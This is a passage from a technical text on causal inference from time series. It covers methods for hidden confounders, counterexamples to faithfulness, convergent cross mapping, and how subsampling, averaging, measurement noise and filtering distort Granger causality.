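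Mastakouri and colleagues test each candidate cause X in two ways, relying on X's dependence on its own past. If any link from X to Y takes one time step, their method accepts X as a cause when $Y_t$ depends on $X_{t-1}$ given $Y_{t-1}$, but does not depend on $X_{t-2}$ given both $Y_{t-1}$ and $X_{t-1}$. If other series are recorded, both tests also condition on one value from each, chosen because it feeds into $Y_{t-1}$.

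To see why this works, add the terms $0.5\,X_{t-1}$ and $0.5\,Y_{t-1}$ to the assignments for $X_t$ and $Y_t$ in the Z example, and compare that system with one in which X really drives Y:

| Inputs to the forecast of $Y_t$ | Error variance, hidden Z drives both | Error variance, X drives Y |
|---|---|---|
| $Y_{t-1}$ | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| $Y_{t-1}$ and $X_{t-1}$ | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| $Y_{t-1}$, $X_{t-1}$ and $X_{t-2}$ | 1.50 | 1.00 |

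In the right-hand column, $X_t = 0.5\,X_{t-1} + N^X_t$ and $Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + X_{t-1} + N^Y_t$. A Granger test cannot distinguish the two systems, because $X_{t-1}$ improves the forecast of $Y_t$ in both. If X is the cause, $X_{t-2}$ adds nothing to the forecast once $X_{t-1}$ is included. If there is a hidden cause Z instead, $X_{t-1}$ is a collider between $X_{t-2}$ and $Z_{t-2}$. Conditioning on $X_{t-1}$ then opens a path from $X_{t-2}$ to $Y_t$, so $X_{t-2}$ improves the forecast and the method rejects X as a cause.

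Instead of causal sufficiency, this method assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness, an unchanging causal graph without loops, and that each observed series influences its own next value. To guarantee that it finds every direct cause of Y that is not confounded by a hidden common cause, it also needs three further conditions. Y must not influence the other series, each influence on Y must act at a single delay, and no hidden series that acts directly on Y may have memory. If these further conditions fail, the method misses causes but should not accept false ones. Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cause-effect inference through spectral independence in linear dynamical systems* that the method also requires sufficiently fast sampling.

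In simulations with more than 500 time steps, Mastakouri and colleagues' method wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of non-causes. It missed from 12% of direct causes in small, sparse graphs to 45% in large, dense ones. With two hidden series, a linear Granger test with a penalty on its coefficients wrongly accepted up to 16% of non-causes and missed at least as many causes. PCMCI, which assumes there are no hidden common causes, wrongly accepted up to 25% of non-causes and missed about 25% of causes. The simulations suited the new method because the graphs satisfied its assumptions and every link was strong.

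The same researchers also tested the method on European dairy prices, looking for causes of the butter price. In the Irish data it picked raw milk and rejected the other products. In the German data it picked raw milk and, wrongly, Edam. The British data had no raw milk price, and the method correctly found no cause. But the price series had fewer than 180 time points, and a test with too little data would also find nothing.

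**Graphs with uncertain arrows.** Fast Causal Inference (FCI) is an older algorithm that does not assume causal sufficiency. It removes the link between two variables if it finds them independent given some set of other variables, then orients the remaining links where it can. Its output distinguishes $X \to Y$ (X is a cause), $X \leftrightarrow Y$ (a hidden common cause, with no influence either way) and $X \circ\!\!\to Y$ (X may be a cause, there may be a hidden one, or both). In the original Z example, FCI with a time order yields only $X \circ\!\!\to Y$. In the version with memory, $X_{t-2}$ is independent of $Y_t$ given $Y_{t-1}$ but becomes dependent when $X_{t-1}$ is also given. This identifies $X_{t-1}$ as a collider and yields $X \leftrightarrow Y$.

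tsFCI, SVAR-FCI and LPCMCI adapt FCI to time series. They assume the Markov condition and faithfulness, and that the causal graph is the same at every time step. Mastakouri and colleagues describe SVAR-FCI as computationally intensive because it tests all lags and conditioning sets, and they note that it also fails when hidden causes have memory. Unlike a Granger test, these methods show in their output when the data leave a causal question unresolved.

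*Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* allows hidden common causes among the candidate causes of Y, but requires the noise in Y to be independent, so it does not help in the Z example, where Z acts on Y itself. The method trains forecasters on some parts of the data, evaluates them on the rest, and adds a correction that reduces the effect of errors in the forecasters. In the paper's simplified form, the corrected score for each case is $2Yg - g^2$, where $g$ is the forecast. This equals $Y^2 - (Y-g)^2$, so the test in effect compares the squared errors of forecasters with and without the candidate on held-out data.

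The researchers tested the method on DREAM3, a benchmark of gene activity with five networks of 100 genes each. It scored between 0.54 and 0.70 at ranking true links above absent ones, where guessing gives 0.5, and beat all its competitors on three of the five networks. The lead is modest on a hard benchmark, and the experiment did not test hidden causes that act on the target.

Adedayo (2026), in *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery*, proposes a check that warns of hidden memory but does not correct the causal graph. The check runs a Granger-style method repeatedly, conditioning on one more past step each time while still looking only for one-step links. If the recorded series contain all the relevant information, the graph should stop changing. If a hidden series has memory, older values remain useful, so links appear or disappear as the history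 grows.

Adedayo simulated ten series over 2,000 steps. Without a hidden series, adding past steps left the graph unchanged in all ten runs. With an autocorrelated hidden driver, the graph changed in all ten runs for one version of the method and in eight for a stricter version. In recordings of 25 neurons from each of four zebrafish larvae, adding one past step reduced the number of links by a net 8% to 27%. These changes were no larger than those in artificial data from a fitted model with one step of memory and no hidden series, but that model fitted the recordings imperfectly, so the comparison is weak evidence. Too few lags, a changing system or measurement problems can also make the graph change.

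The check also fails on the original Z example. Because that Z has no memory, nothing before $X_{t-1}$ helps to forecast $Y_t$, and the false link from X to Y remains no matter how many past steps the analyst adds.

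## Causal influence that leaves no forecast gain

A hidden common cause can produce a forecast gain where there is no influence. Conversely, X can act on Y even though the past of X does not improve the best forecast of Y. Theorem 10.3 excludes this case by assuming faithfulness. The four systems below are standard counterexamples to faithfulness. X acts directly on Y in all of them, but a full test misses this influence in only two.

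| System | Assignments | Pairwise gain | Full-test gain | Does setting X alone change Y's probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exclusive-or | $Y_t := X_{t-1} \oplus W_{t-1}$ | no | yes | no |
| cancellation | $Y_t := K_{t-1} - X_{t-2} + N^Y_t$ and $K_t := X_{t-1} + N^K_t$ | no | yes | no |
| cancellation without noise in K | the same, but $K_t := X_{t-1}$ | no | no | no |
| mutual copying | $Y_t := X_{t-1}$ and $X_t := Y_{t-1}$ | no | no | yes |

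### Exclusive-or

Let X and W be independent series of fair coin tosses, coded 0 and 1, and let $Y_t$ be 1 if exactly one of $X_{t-1}$ and $W_{t-1}$ was 1, and 0 otherwise. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X was, so the expected log loss in a pairwise test is 0.69 nats with or without the past of X, and the same holds for W. A forecaster with the pasts of both X and W predicts Y perfectly, so the forecast gain from X in a full test is 0.69 nats, or one bit, the most that any input can contribute to forecasting a yes-or-no outcome.

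This system is the same as the coin example in the section on the theorem, except that W is recorded here, so the full test detects X.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, used the exclusive-or system to show that pairwise transfer entropy can miss an influence. They also object to crediting the whole bit to X when the full test finds it, because neither series alone contains any information about Y and the bit could just as well be credited to W. Conditioning on W removes the information about Y that X and W share, and adds the information that they carry only jointly. James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information from one series to another. Their argument counts against reading the bit as an amount that X sends to Y, but not against a causal arrow from X to Y, because changing X while holding W fixed always changes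 Y.

The pairwise gain is zero only if W is exactly fair. If W is 1 on 60% of tosses, the gain from X alone is 0.02 nats. An engineer who screened candidate inputs one at a time would probably still discard both X and W, although together they predict Y perfectly.

### Two routes that cancel

In the second system, X raises Y through K and lowers it directly by the same amount. Suppose X and both noise terms are white noise with variance 1. Substituting the assignment for K into the one for Y gives $Y_t = N^K_{t-1} + N^Y_t$, which does not contain X.

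| Inputs to the forecast of $Y_t$ | Error variance |
|---|---|
| past of Y | 2.0 |
| past of Y and X | 2.0 |
| past of Y and K | 1.5 |
| past of Y, K and X | 1.0 |

The pairwise test shows no forecast gain, but the full test shows a clear one, because a forecaster given both K and X can subtract one from the other and recover $N^K_{t-1}$ exactly.

Each test matches a different experiment. If someone sets X to 10 and lets K respond, the distribution of Y does not change, so the *total influence* of X is zero. If someone sets X to 10 and holds K fixed, the expected value of Y falls by 10, so the *direct influence* is -10. An operator who wants to move Y by moving X needs to know the total influence, while an engineer who plans to disconnect K needs to know the direct influence, because Y would respond fully to X without K.

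In a time series, effects cancel only if their delays match as well as their coefficients. If the direct effect took one step instead of two, holding X at 10 would lower Y by 10 for one step before K compensated. A pairwise test would then detect X, because the past of X would reduce the error variance from 3.7 to 2.0.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) analyse the same arrangement for three normally distributed variables in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. If $X_1$ affects $X_2$ with weight $a_{12}$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$ with weight $a_{23}$, and $X_1$ affects $X_3$ directly with weight $a_{13}$, the covariance of $X_1$ and $X_3$ is $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23}$, which is zero if $a_{13} = -a_{12}a_{23}$. Once $X_2$ is known, the covariance depends only on $a_{13}$, so it is zero only if the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_3$ is missing. They conclude that an analyst who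 knows the time order need only test whether each weight is zero, and the problem of faithfulness does not arise. Their argument is the linear counterpart of the argument from causal minimality in the section on the theorem.

### Copying without noise

The full test loses this advantage when K has no noise, because K is then an exact copy of X, one step later. The forecast error variance is 1.0 with any combination of inputs, although X still acts directly on Y.

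In an example from *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006), two series X and Y each copy the other's last value. If they start at 0 and 1, in either order, both alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Each series' own past predicts it perfectly, so the other's past adds nothing and the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Yet changing one value of X changes Y one step later, X again the step after that, and so on forever.

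Ay and Polani compare this system with another in which neither series affects the other and each simply inverts its own last value. The two systems produce identical recordings, so neither Granger's method nor any more sophisticated analysis of the recordings can tell them apart, but an intervention can. Ay and Polani's measure of influence, which they calculate from the probabilities that would follow an intervention, is one bit for the copying system and zero for the inverting one.

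The copying system satisfies causal minimality, since deleting the arrow from X to Y would leave Y's dependence on X unexplained. It violates the other condition in Theorem 10.4, a strictly positive density. To separate the effect of $X_{t-1}$ on $Y_t$ from that of Y's own past, an analyst needs $X_{t-1}$ to be sometimes 0 and sometimes 1 after the same history of Y. Copying never produces this variation, so the rival explanations differ only in their predictions for combinations that never occur.

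Peters and colleagues consider the example rather artificial because a real copying process would make occasional errors. Any error rate above zero makes the forecast gain positive, though the gain may be tiny compared with the influence. A later section covers this problem of measuring strength.

### Deterministic ecosystems

Some ecologists think that near-deterministic systems are common in nature. Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems*, simulated two interacting species with no randomness:

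$$X_{t+1} := X_t\,(3.8 - 3.8X_t - 0.02Y_t)$$
$$Y_{t+1} := Y_t\,(3.5 - 3.5Y_t - 0.1X_t)$$

Both populations fluctuate chaotically, and over 1,000 steps their correlation was only 0.005. A forecaster can predict X without the record of Y. Suppose X was 0.400 and then 0.908. Solving the first assignment for Y gives 0.500 at the earlier step. The second assignment then gives 0.855 for Y at the later step, and the first gives 0.302 for the next value of X. The past of X therefore determines its future exactly, so a Granger test with an optimal forecaster would wrongly indicate that Y does not affect X.

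A theorem by Floris Takens generalises this result. Roughly, enough successive values of one variable in a deterministic system usually determine the state of the whole system. Sugihara and colleagues say that such systems lack *separability*, meaning that deleting the cause's record does not remove information about the cause from the forecast, because the effect's record contains it too.

They extend this objection to noisy dynamic systems, where it is weaker. The calculation above divides by the small coefficient 0.02, so an error of 0.001 in the second value of X shifts the inferred value of Y by 0.125. Random disturbances to X of that size would make the record of Y useful again. The gain could still be hard to detect, because a change of 0.1 in Y moves the next value of X by only about 0.002.

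Butler and colleagues use a similar pair to argue that determinism also produces false links. In their system, X acts on Y but not the reverse, and X can be calculated from two successive values of Y, so they expect a Granger test to find a link from Y to X. But X's own last value determines X exactly, so an optimal forecaster would gain nothing from Y. A false link could come only from a forecaster that makes poor use of X's past, or from measurement errors.

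**Convergent cross mapping.** Sugihara and colleagues propose a method called convergent cross mapping (CCM), which estimates the cause from the effect. If weather drives a fish population, the fish record should contain traces of the weather, whereas the weather record should contain no traces of the fish. To test whether X acts on Y, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Describe each moment by a few successive values of Y.
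2. For a given moment, find the other moments at which those values were most similar.
3. Estimate X at the given moment from its values at those other moments.
4. Correlate the estimates with the true values of X, and repeat with longer stretches of the recording.

If X acts on Y, the correlation should rise toward a limit as the recording gets longer, because a longer recording contains closer matches.

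In a laboratory recording of a microscopic predator and its prey, CCM indicated influence in both directions. Sugihara and colleagues also applied it to sardine and anchovy catches in California, which tended to peak at different times in the twentieth century. They could partly recover sea temperature from either species' catch record, but could not recover one species' record from the other's. They concluded that both species respond to temperature, or to something it is a proxy for, and do not interact. This is plausible, but failing to detect a signal in a few decades of catches is weak evidence that the species do not interact.

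Sugihara and colleagues acknowledged that if X drives Y very strongly, the two become synchronised, each can be estimated from the other, and one-way influence looks mutual. In *Inferring causality from noisy time series data*, Mønster, Fusaroli and colleagues (2016) varied the coupling and the noise in simulated pairs like the one above. CCM got the direction of influence wrong in synchronised series and also at intermediate strengths of coupling.

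A more practical problem is that CCM can mistake shared rhythms for interaction. Cobey and Baskerville (2016) simulated two strains of a pathogen in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*. The original version of CCM falsely detected interactions between independent strains that oscillated at similar frequencies. Interpreting the results with other criteria removed this error, but the method remained sensitive to random disturbances and to changes in the underlying dynamics.

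Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026), in *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, simulated ten-year records of two viruses that share a winter season and resemble influenza and RSV, a common respiratory virus. When the viruses did not interact, convergent cross mapping (CCM) correctly reported no interaction in only 33% of cases, compared with 31% for Granger causality and 33% for transfer entropy. CCM also missed 28% of the real interactions, compared with 19% for Granger causality and 8% for transfer entropy, so it is not a remedy for the links that Granger tests miss in data like these.

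### Near-violations

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact violations are improbable. Cancellation requires $a_{13}$ to equal $-a_{12}a_{23}$ exactly, which has probability zero if the three weights are drawn from any smooth distribution. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) describes this as perhaps the most powerful and frequently used defence. A related defence is that an independence caused by cancellation is unstable because a slight change in the weights can destroy it, whereas one implied by the graph holds for any weights.

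In a finite recording, however, a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one. If the direct weight in the cancellation example is −0.9 instead of −1, the total influence of X is 0.1, and the past of X lowers the pairwise error variance from 2.01 to 2.00. With 200 time steps, the pairwise F statistic would be about 1. Reaching the threshold of 3.9 would take about 770 steps. The full test still detects X easily at 200 steps, with an F statistic of about 79.

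Statisticians use *strong faithfulness* to describe what finite data can reveal. For normally distributed variables, it requires the partial correlation between two variables given a set of others to exceed some threshold λ in absolute value whenever that set fails to d-separate them. A correlation of 0.1 becomes significant at the 5% level with about 400 independent observations, and one of 0.01 with about 38,000.

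To measure how often strong faithfulness fails, Uhler and colleagues generated random graphs with 10 variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, and drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Nearly all of the systems violated strong faithfulness for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01, and about 70% even for λ = 0.001. Exact violations form surfaces in the space of possible weights, but there are many of these surfaces and they curve, so most points lie near one. Requiring every weight to be large helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, which have more paths whose effects can cancel.

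These figures apply to algorithms that test pairs of variables given many different sets of others, as FCI does. They are too pessimistic for a full Granger test, which uses the time order and makes one comparison per arrow. A graph like Uhler and colleagues' has about 10 arrows. If their weights are uniform between −1 and 1, the probability that at least one is within 0.01 of zero is about 10%, compared with the 90% above. Even an arrow with a large weight may give little forecast gain, because the other recorded series may already explain most of X's variation.

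### Regulators that cancel by design

The argument from improbability relies on the weights being unrelated to one another. In a regulator, they are tuned together to keep something steady, so cancellation is expected. Engineers tune a heating system so that the weather does not affect the room's temperature, and evolution has tuned the body to keep its temperature steady in hot and cold surroundings.

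The cancellation example can model such a system. Let X be a disturbance, such as a change in the weather, and K a controller that senses it and offsets its direct effect on Y. As before, a pairwise test does not detect X's influence. Whether a full test detects it depends on the controller's precision. With noise of variance 1 in K, the past of X lowers the forecast's error variance by 0.5. With noise of variance 0.01, the reduction is only 0.01, and the F statistic for 200 steps would be about 2. Detecting the disturbance therefore takes a longer recording when the controller is more precise.

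An ordinary thermostat responds to the room instead of the weather, and it can conceal its own influence. Let $Y_t$ be the room's deviation from the target temperature and $H_t$ the heating relative to its normal level:

$$Y_t := Y_{t-1} + H_{t-1} + N_t, \qquad H_t := -0.25\,Y_{t-1}$$

With noise of variance 1, the thermostat keeps the variance of the room temperature at about 3. If someone holds the heating at its normal level, the variance grows by 1 at every step without limit. Yet the past of H adds nothing to a forecast of Y, because $H_{t-1}$ is an exact function of $Y_{t-2}$, which the forecaster already has. Both the pairwise and the full test therefore indicate that the heating has no influence on the room.

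Real regulators are not this exact. Heaters switch late, sensors drift and bodies vary, so a regulator's past usually improves the forecast only slightly, rather than not at all. The probability-zero argument still offers little reassurance, because the tuning that makes a regulator useful also keeps the system close to a violation.

An experimenter can solve the problem by disturbing the regulator. If someone adds independent random changes of variance 1 to the heating, including the past of H lowers the forecast's error variance from 2 to 1, and the influence is detectable even in a short recording. Mønster and colleagues similarly suggest injecting controlled noise into strongly coupled systems in which CCM fails.

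## Instantaneous effects, slow sampling and measurement noise

In most of the examples so far, the recording contains the exact value of each series at every step, which is rare in practice. A camera takes a frame every second or two, a statistics office publishes quarterly averages, and every sensor adds some error. The recorded series may then violate the causal Markov condition even if the underlying process obeys it, because the true values that were skipped, averaged or distorted act as hidden variables.

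### Influence within one time step

Theorem 10.3 assumes there are no instantaneous effects. Granger argued in 1988 that such effects disappear at a fine enough time resolution, because physical influence takes time. But they reappear when sampling is too slow. If a pedestrian reacts to a neighbour within half a second and the camera takes one frame every two seconds, much of the reaction appears in the same frame as its cause.

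Suppose that X acts on Y within a single step, and that both noise terms have variance 1:

$$X_t := 0.5\,X_{t-1} + N^X_t, \qquad Y_t := X_t + N^Y_t$$

The table gives the error variance of the best forecast of $Y_t$, and also the error variance when X is white noise with variance 1.

| Inputs to the forecast of $Y_t$ | X has memory | X is white noise |
|---|---|---|
| past of Y | 2.133 | 2.000 |
| past of Y and X | 2.000 | 2.000 |
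| past of Y and X, and $X_t$ | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The past of X helps predict Y only because $X_{t-1}$ carries information about $X_t$. If X has no memory, its past doesn't help, and a Granger test fails to detect an influence that accounts for half the variance of Y.

Giving the forecaster the present value of X as well detects the dependence but not its direction. Given the past, $X_t$ halves the error variance for $Y_t$, from 2 to 1, and $Y_t$ halves the error variance for $X_t$, from 1 to 0.5. Both gains are 0.35 nats, so the test would indicate equally strong influence in both directions. Granger raised this objection in 1988.

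The test that uses only past values gets the direction right here. Y's past does not improve the forecast of X, whose error variance is 1 either way. In Remark 10.5, Peters and colleagues call it a paradox that a model wrongly leaving out the present value supports a firmer causal conclusion than one that includes it. The conclusion is firmer because part 1 of Theorem 10.4 holds for two series even with instantaneous effects. If X does act on Y, X's past will usually improve the forecast of Y somewhat, because past values in most series help predict the present one. But the gain is much smaller than with X's present value included, at 0.03 nats in the example.

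González-Pérez shows how instantaneous effects break the Markov condition. Any linear model with them has the same distribution as a model that has only lagged effects but correlated noise terms. The example becomes

$$Y_t = 0.5\,X_{t-1} + (N^X_t + N^Y_t),$$

in which the noise of Y contains the noise of X, and the two have a correlation of 0.71. In a graph with only lagged arrows, $X_t$ and $Y_t$ should be independent given the past, and they are not.

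The data can sometimes settle the direction. If $Y_t$ acted on $X_t$, then $X_t$ would be a collider between $X_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$, and those two would be independent. In the example they are correlated, which rules out this direction. Peters and colleagues prove more generally that if every series influences its own later values and the summary graph has no loops, the conditional independences determine the full time graph, including instantaneous arrows. Restricting the form of the model, as TiMINo does, can also identify the direction. *Causal Ordering for Structure Learning from Time Series* (2025) lists the requirements of this approach besides independent noise: no hidden common causes, no loops within a time step, and influences that are, for instance, either linear with non-normal noise or nonlinear with normal noise.

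### Recordings that skip steps

*Subsampling* means keeping only every second or every seventh value of a process, for example. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* gives the example of measuring a daily process once a week. Taking weekly averages instead distorts the data differently.

*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016) separates the graph at the speed of the system from the graph at the speed of measurement, which follows from the fast one by eliminating the unseen steps. If a camera films the file of walkers every two seconds instead of every second, substitution gives

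$$B_t = 0.25\,B_{t-2} + 0.5\,A_{t-2} + \dots$$
$$C_t = 0.25\,C_{t-2} + 0.5\,B_{t-2} + 0.25\,A_{t-2} + \dots$$

where the dots stand for noise. The slow graph has an arrow from A to C that the fast graph lacks, because B's heading in the unseen second carries A's influence. The headings of A and B in the same frame also have a correlation of 0.18 given all earlier frames, since both depend on A's heading in the unseen second. That correlation is not an instantaneous effect, because turning A in one frame does not change B in the same frame.

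Whether the slow graph is wrong depends on the intervention. According to Peters and colleagues, a model with the unseen steps substituted out correctly describes interventions at the observed times. If someone turns A by 10 degrees in one filmed second, the slow model correctly predicts that two seconds later B will have turned by 5 degrees and C by 2.5. But if someone also holds A at 10 degrees through the unseen second, B turns by 7.5 degrees, and only the fast model can predict that.

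Subsampling can also create a link from a series that influences nothing. Let X be a logger that writes down Y one step late, and let Y depend on its value three steps earlier, with noise of variance 1:

$$X_t := Y_{t-1}, \qquad Y_t := 0.8\,Y_{t-3} + N^Y_t$$

When every step is sampled, Y's own past contains everything in the log, so X adds nothing. If an analyst has only every second step, $Y_{t-3}$ is missing from the record of Y, but the logger wrote it down at step $t-2$, which is in the recording. The past of X therefore lowers the error variance from 1.64 to 1.00. $Y_{t-3}$ is then a hidden common cause of $X_{t-2}$ and $Y_t$, even though the analyst has recorded every relevant series. *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (2025) makes this point in general terms.

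*On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling* (Anderson, Deistler and Dufour, 2018) gives a similar counterexample, in which keeping every second value of a one-way system creates a false link in the opposite direction to the true one. This corrected Victor Solo's 2007 claim that subsampling preserves the absence of Granger causality. Such a reversal requires a process with a memory longer than one step, because if $Y_t$ depended only on $Y_{t-1}$, then $Y_{t-2}$ would make the recorded $Y_{t-3}$ redundant.

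A real link can vanish just as completely. Suppose each of two series follows the other:

$$X_t := 0.8\,Y_{t-1} + N^X_t, \qquad Y_t := 0.8\,X_{t-1} + N^Y_t$$

When every step is recorded, using the past of Y lowers the error variance for X from 1.64 to 1.00. When only every second step is recorded, each series depends only on its own previous recorded value. If the noise terms all have the same distribution, this recording has the same distribution as one from a system in which each series depends only on its own past, so no analysis of the recording could distinguish the two systems.

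Methods for recovering the fast graph must account for this ambiguity. The 2016 work on constraint optimization treats the measured dependences as constraints on the fast graph and allows for an unknown sampling rate. *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming* (Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of logic programming to find the most probable fast graph, and returns the set of equally possible graphs for an expert to choose from.

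*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that the causal relations can be completely recovered without assuming they are linear. An unrecorded value affects a later, recorded value of the same series, which can therefore serve as a proxy for it. One of the paper's examples is brain atrophy, which doctors usually monitor with a scan every six months, so interactions between regions in the months between go unrecorded. This result does not contradict the example of the two series that follow each other, because there the unrecorded values of X do not affect the recorded values of X.

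### Averages over time

Many instruments record an average over an interval instead of a momentary value. Peters and colleagues warn that averaging may change the type of model that fits the data and makes interventions harder to define. Suppose that Y copies X one day late and that an analyst has weekly averages. Raising X by 7 on either Monday or Sunday raises its weekly average by 1, but the Monday change raises Y's average in the same week, and the Sunday change raises it in the next. "Setting the average of X to 1" can therefore refer to many interventions with different effects. Subsampled data avoid this problem because each recorded value is the value at one moment.

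Averaging also makes lagged influence look simultaneous. In daily data where $Y_t := X_{t-1} + N^Y_t$, and X and the noise are white noise with variance 1, the past of X halves the error variance of the forecast of Y. With weekly averages it lowers the error variance by only 1.6%, because just one of the seven values of X that affect this week's Y comes from last week. Adding this week's average of X lowers it by a further 37%. *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) describes what happens when each recorded point averages enough raw points of a linear system. The recorded points look independent over time, and all the links look simultaneous. The paper proposes ignoring time order in that case and applying methods designed for data without it. Those methods need other information to determine causal direction, such as the restrictions on noise in the TiMINo conditions.

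With shorter averages, a one-way influence can look mutual. Let X again be the logger, $X_t := Y_{t-1}$, and let $Y_t := 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + N^Y_t$, with noise of variance 1. An analyst who has averages over successive pairs of steps would find these error variances:

| Target | From the target's own past | From both pasts |
|---|---|---|
| average of X | 0.857 | 0.250 |
| average of Y | 0.857 | 0.813 |

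The link in the top row is true because Y determines X, but the link in the bottom row is false. There, the two averages cover windows one step apart, so together they give the last single value of Y, which predicts the next average better than Y's own averages do. According to *The Granularity Paradox* (2026), Tiao and Wei showed in 1976 that aggregation can turn a one-way relationship into apparent feedback.

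### Measurement noise

The logger also produces a false link if the record of Y is noisy. Let $Y_t := 0.9\,Y_{t-1} + N^Y_t$, and suppose that a sensor measures Y with an independent error of variance 1, while the logger X records the true Y exactly, one step late. The best forecast of the sensor's next reading from its past readings has an error variance of 2.484. Adding the past of X lowers it to 2.405, although X influences nothing. If Y were sampled at every step and measured without error, the log would add nothing to a forecast from Y's own past. With noisy readings, the true $Y_{t-2}$ is a hidden common cause of $X_{t-1}$ and the present reading.

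The false gain grows if the analyst uses too few lags. Averaging out the sensor's error takes many past readings, so a baseline that uses only one has an error variance of 2.681. The apparent gain from X is then three and a half times as large, and with 200 time steps the F statistic would be about 23, far above the 5% threshold.

Anderson and colleagues worked out when this can happen for two series or two groups of series, assuming that the process is stationary and the measurement errors are independent of it and of each other. If only the candidate cause X has measurement error, the noise neither creates nor removes Granger causality from X to Y. Almost any noise in the target Y creates a false link from X to Y, unless Y is white noise or the two series are independent. A finding of no Granger causality from X to a noisy Y therefore suggests that the true series are probably linked, since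 the noise would otherwise have created a false link.

Measurement noise in X cannot remove a link but can weaken it. In the earlier example, where X's past lowers the error variance from 1.16 to 1.00, measuring X with noise of variance 1 means that its past lowers the error variance only to 1.08. A short recording could then miss the link. Noise in a third series can make an indirect influence look direct. Suppose A is white noise, $B_t := A_{t-1} + N^B_t$ and $C_t := B_{t-1} + N^C_t$, all with noise of variance 1. If the analyst measures B with an error of variance 1, the past of A lowers the error variance for C from 1.67 to 1.50 in a full test. A appears to influence C directly because A's past provides information about B that the noisy record of B lacks.

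Anderson and colleagues prove that when the noise variance is small, the false gain shrinks at least as fast as the square of that variance. In the logger example, reducing the variance of the sensor's error from 1 to 0.1 lowers the false gain from 0.079 to 0.0005.

Running the recording backwards is one check against noise artefacts. A true influence should change direction, because the effect now comes before the cause. In the logger example, the sensor's past halves the error variance of the forecast of X, from 1.0 to 0.5, a far larger gain than the false one. In the reversed recording, X's past cuts the error variance of the sensor forecast from 2.484 to 1.000, and the sensor's past adds nothing to the forecast of X. This reversal confirms that the influence runs from Y to X. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) explains that researchers first justified the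 check for signals that are correlated but do not interact, and that its behaviour when signals do interact was poorly understood.

### Filters and mismatched clocks

Engineers often filter signals before analysing them, for example to remove a trend or mains hum. In 2011 the neuroscientists Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth claimed that no invertible filter changes Granger causality. Anderson and colleagues qualify this claim. A filter does not create a link if it computes the new Y only from present and past values of Y and a second filter of the same kind can undo it, but a filter that mixes the series can create a link or hide a real one. For example, if X and Y are independent white noise with variance 1, and preprocessing replaces $Y_t$ with $Y_t + 0.5\,X_{t-1}$, the past of X lowers the error variance of a forecast of the new Y from 1.25 to 1.00.

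A delay is a filter that no forward-looking formula can undo without future values, and it can reverse a direction. In an example from the same paper, X follows Y two steps late, plus noise:

$$X_t := Y_{t-2} + N^X_t$$

If Y is recorded three steps late, the recorded value of X at step $t-1$ already contains the value of Y that will appear at step $t$. If all noise has variance 1, using the past of X to forecast the delayed Y halves the error variance.

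Unequal sampling rates introduce delays of this kind into ordinary data. *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales* (2026) examines recordings that combine fast and slow signals from the brain and body. Analysts often put these signals on one time grid by holding the last slow value until the next arrives or by interpolating between two values. In the paper's benchmark, both methods reversed arrows in the inferred graph. Holding gives the forecaster an out-of-date value, while interpolating gives it part of a value that has not yet occurred. Putting all the signals on a coarse grid turned indirect paths into direct arrows, and a fine grid needed too many lags to capture the slow relationships. The proposed method predicts each signal at its own rate.

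Choosing the time grid is difficult even with a single sampling rate. *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing* (2026) discusses a case in which experts put an influence's delay at about 8 milliseconds, and the analysis could detect it only within a limited range of timing settings.

Anderson and colleagues do not regard all of this as a defect. They argue that different mechanisms may matter for hourly and yearly decisions, just as different laws describe physics at small and large scales, so Granger causality at several sampling rates can be informative. That is a good reason to report the sampling rate with the result, but it supports the test only as a statement about prediction and does not justify inferring the fast graph from a slow recording.

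### The dispute in neuroscience

Brain recordings combine all of these problems, and neuroscientists have publicly debated what they can learn from Granger causality. The debate concerned a version that splits the forecast gain by frequency, which suits oscillating signals. Patrick Stokes's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, reported that the usual calculation produced large biases or large uncertainties, and even negative values, which a true gain cannot have. Stokes and his supervisor, Patrick Purdon, published the critique in 2017.

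The trouble comes from fitting two separate regressions, one with the candidate cause and one without. Even if the full system needs only a few lags, a model that omits one of the series generally needs infinitely many, like the noisy readings of Y above. In Stokes and Purdon's simulation, a signal at 40 Hz drove one at 10 Hz, which drove one at 50 Hz. Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017) repeated it 100 times in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* and confirmed that the estimates were strongly biased with three lags and varied enormously with 20. The remedy is to fit only the full model and calculate from it how well the best forecaster without the candidate would do. Faes and colleagues found that this gave accurate estimates.

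Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, pointed out that several such methods had existed for years, including one in their own widely used software. They ran the same system 10,000 times with 500 observations each, and with such a method the exaggerated bias and variance disappeared. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, had already accepted that a single model fixes the calculation, but noted that many analysts still fit two.

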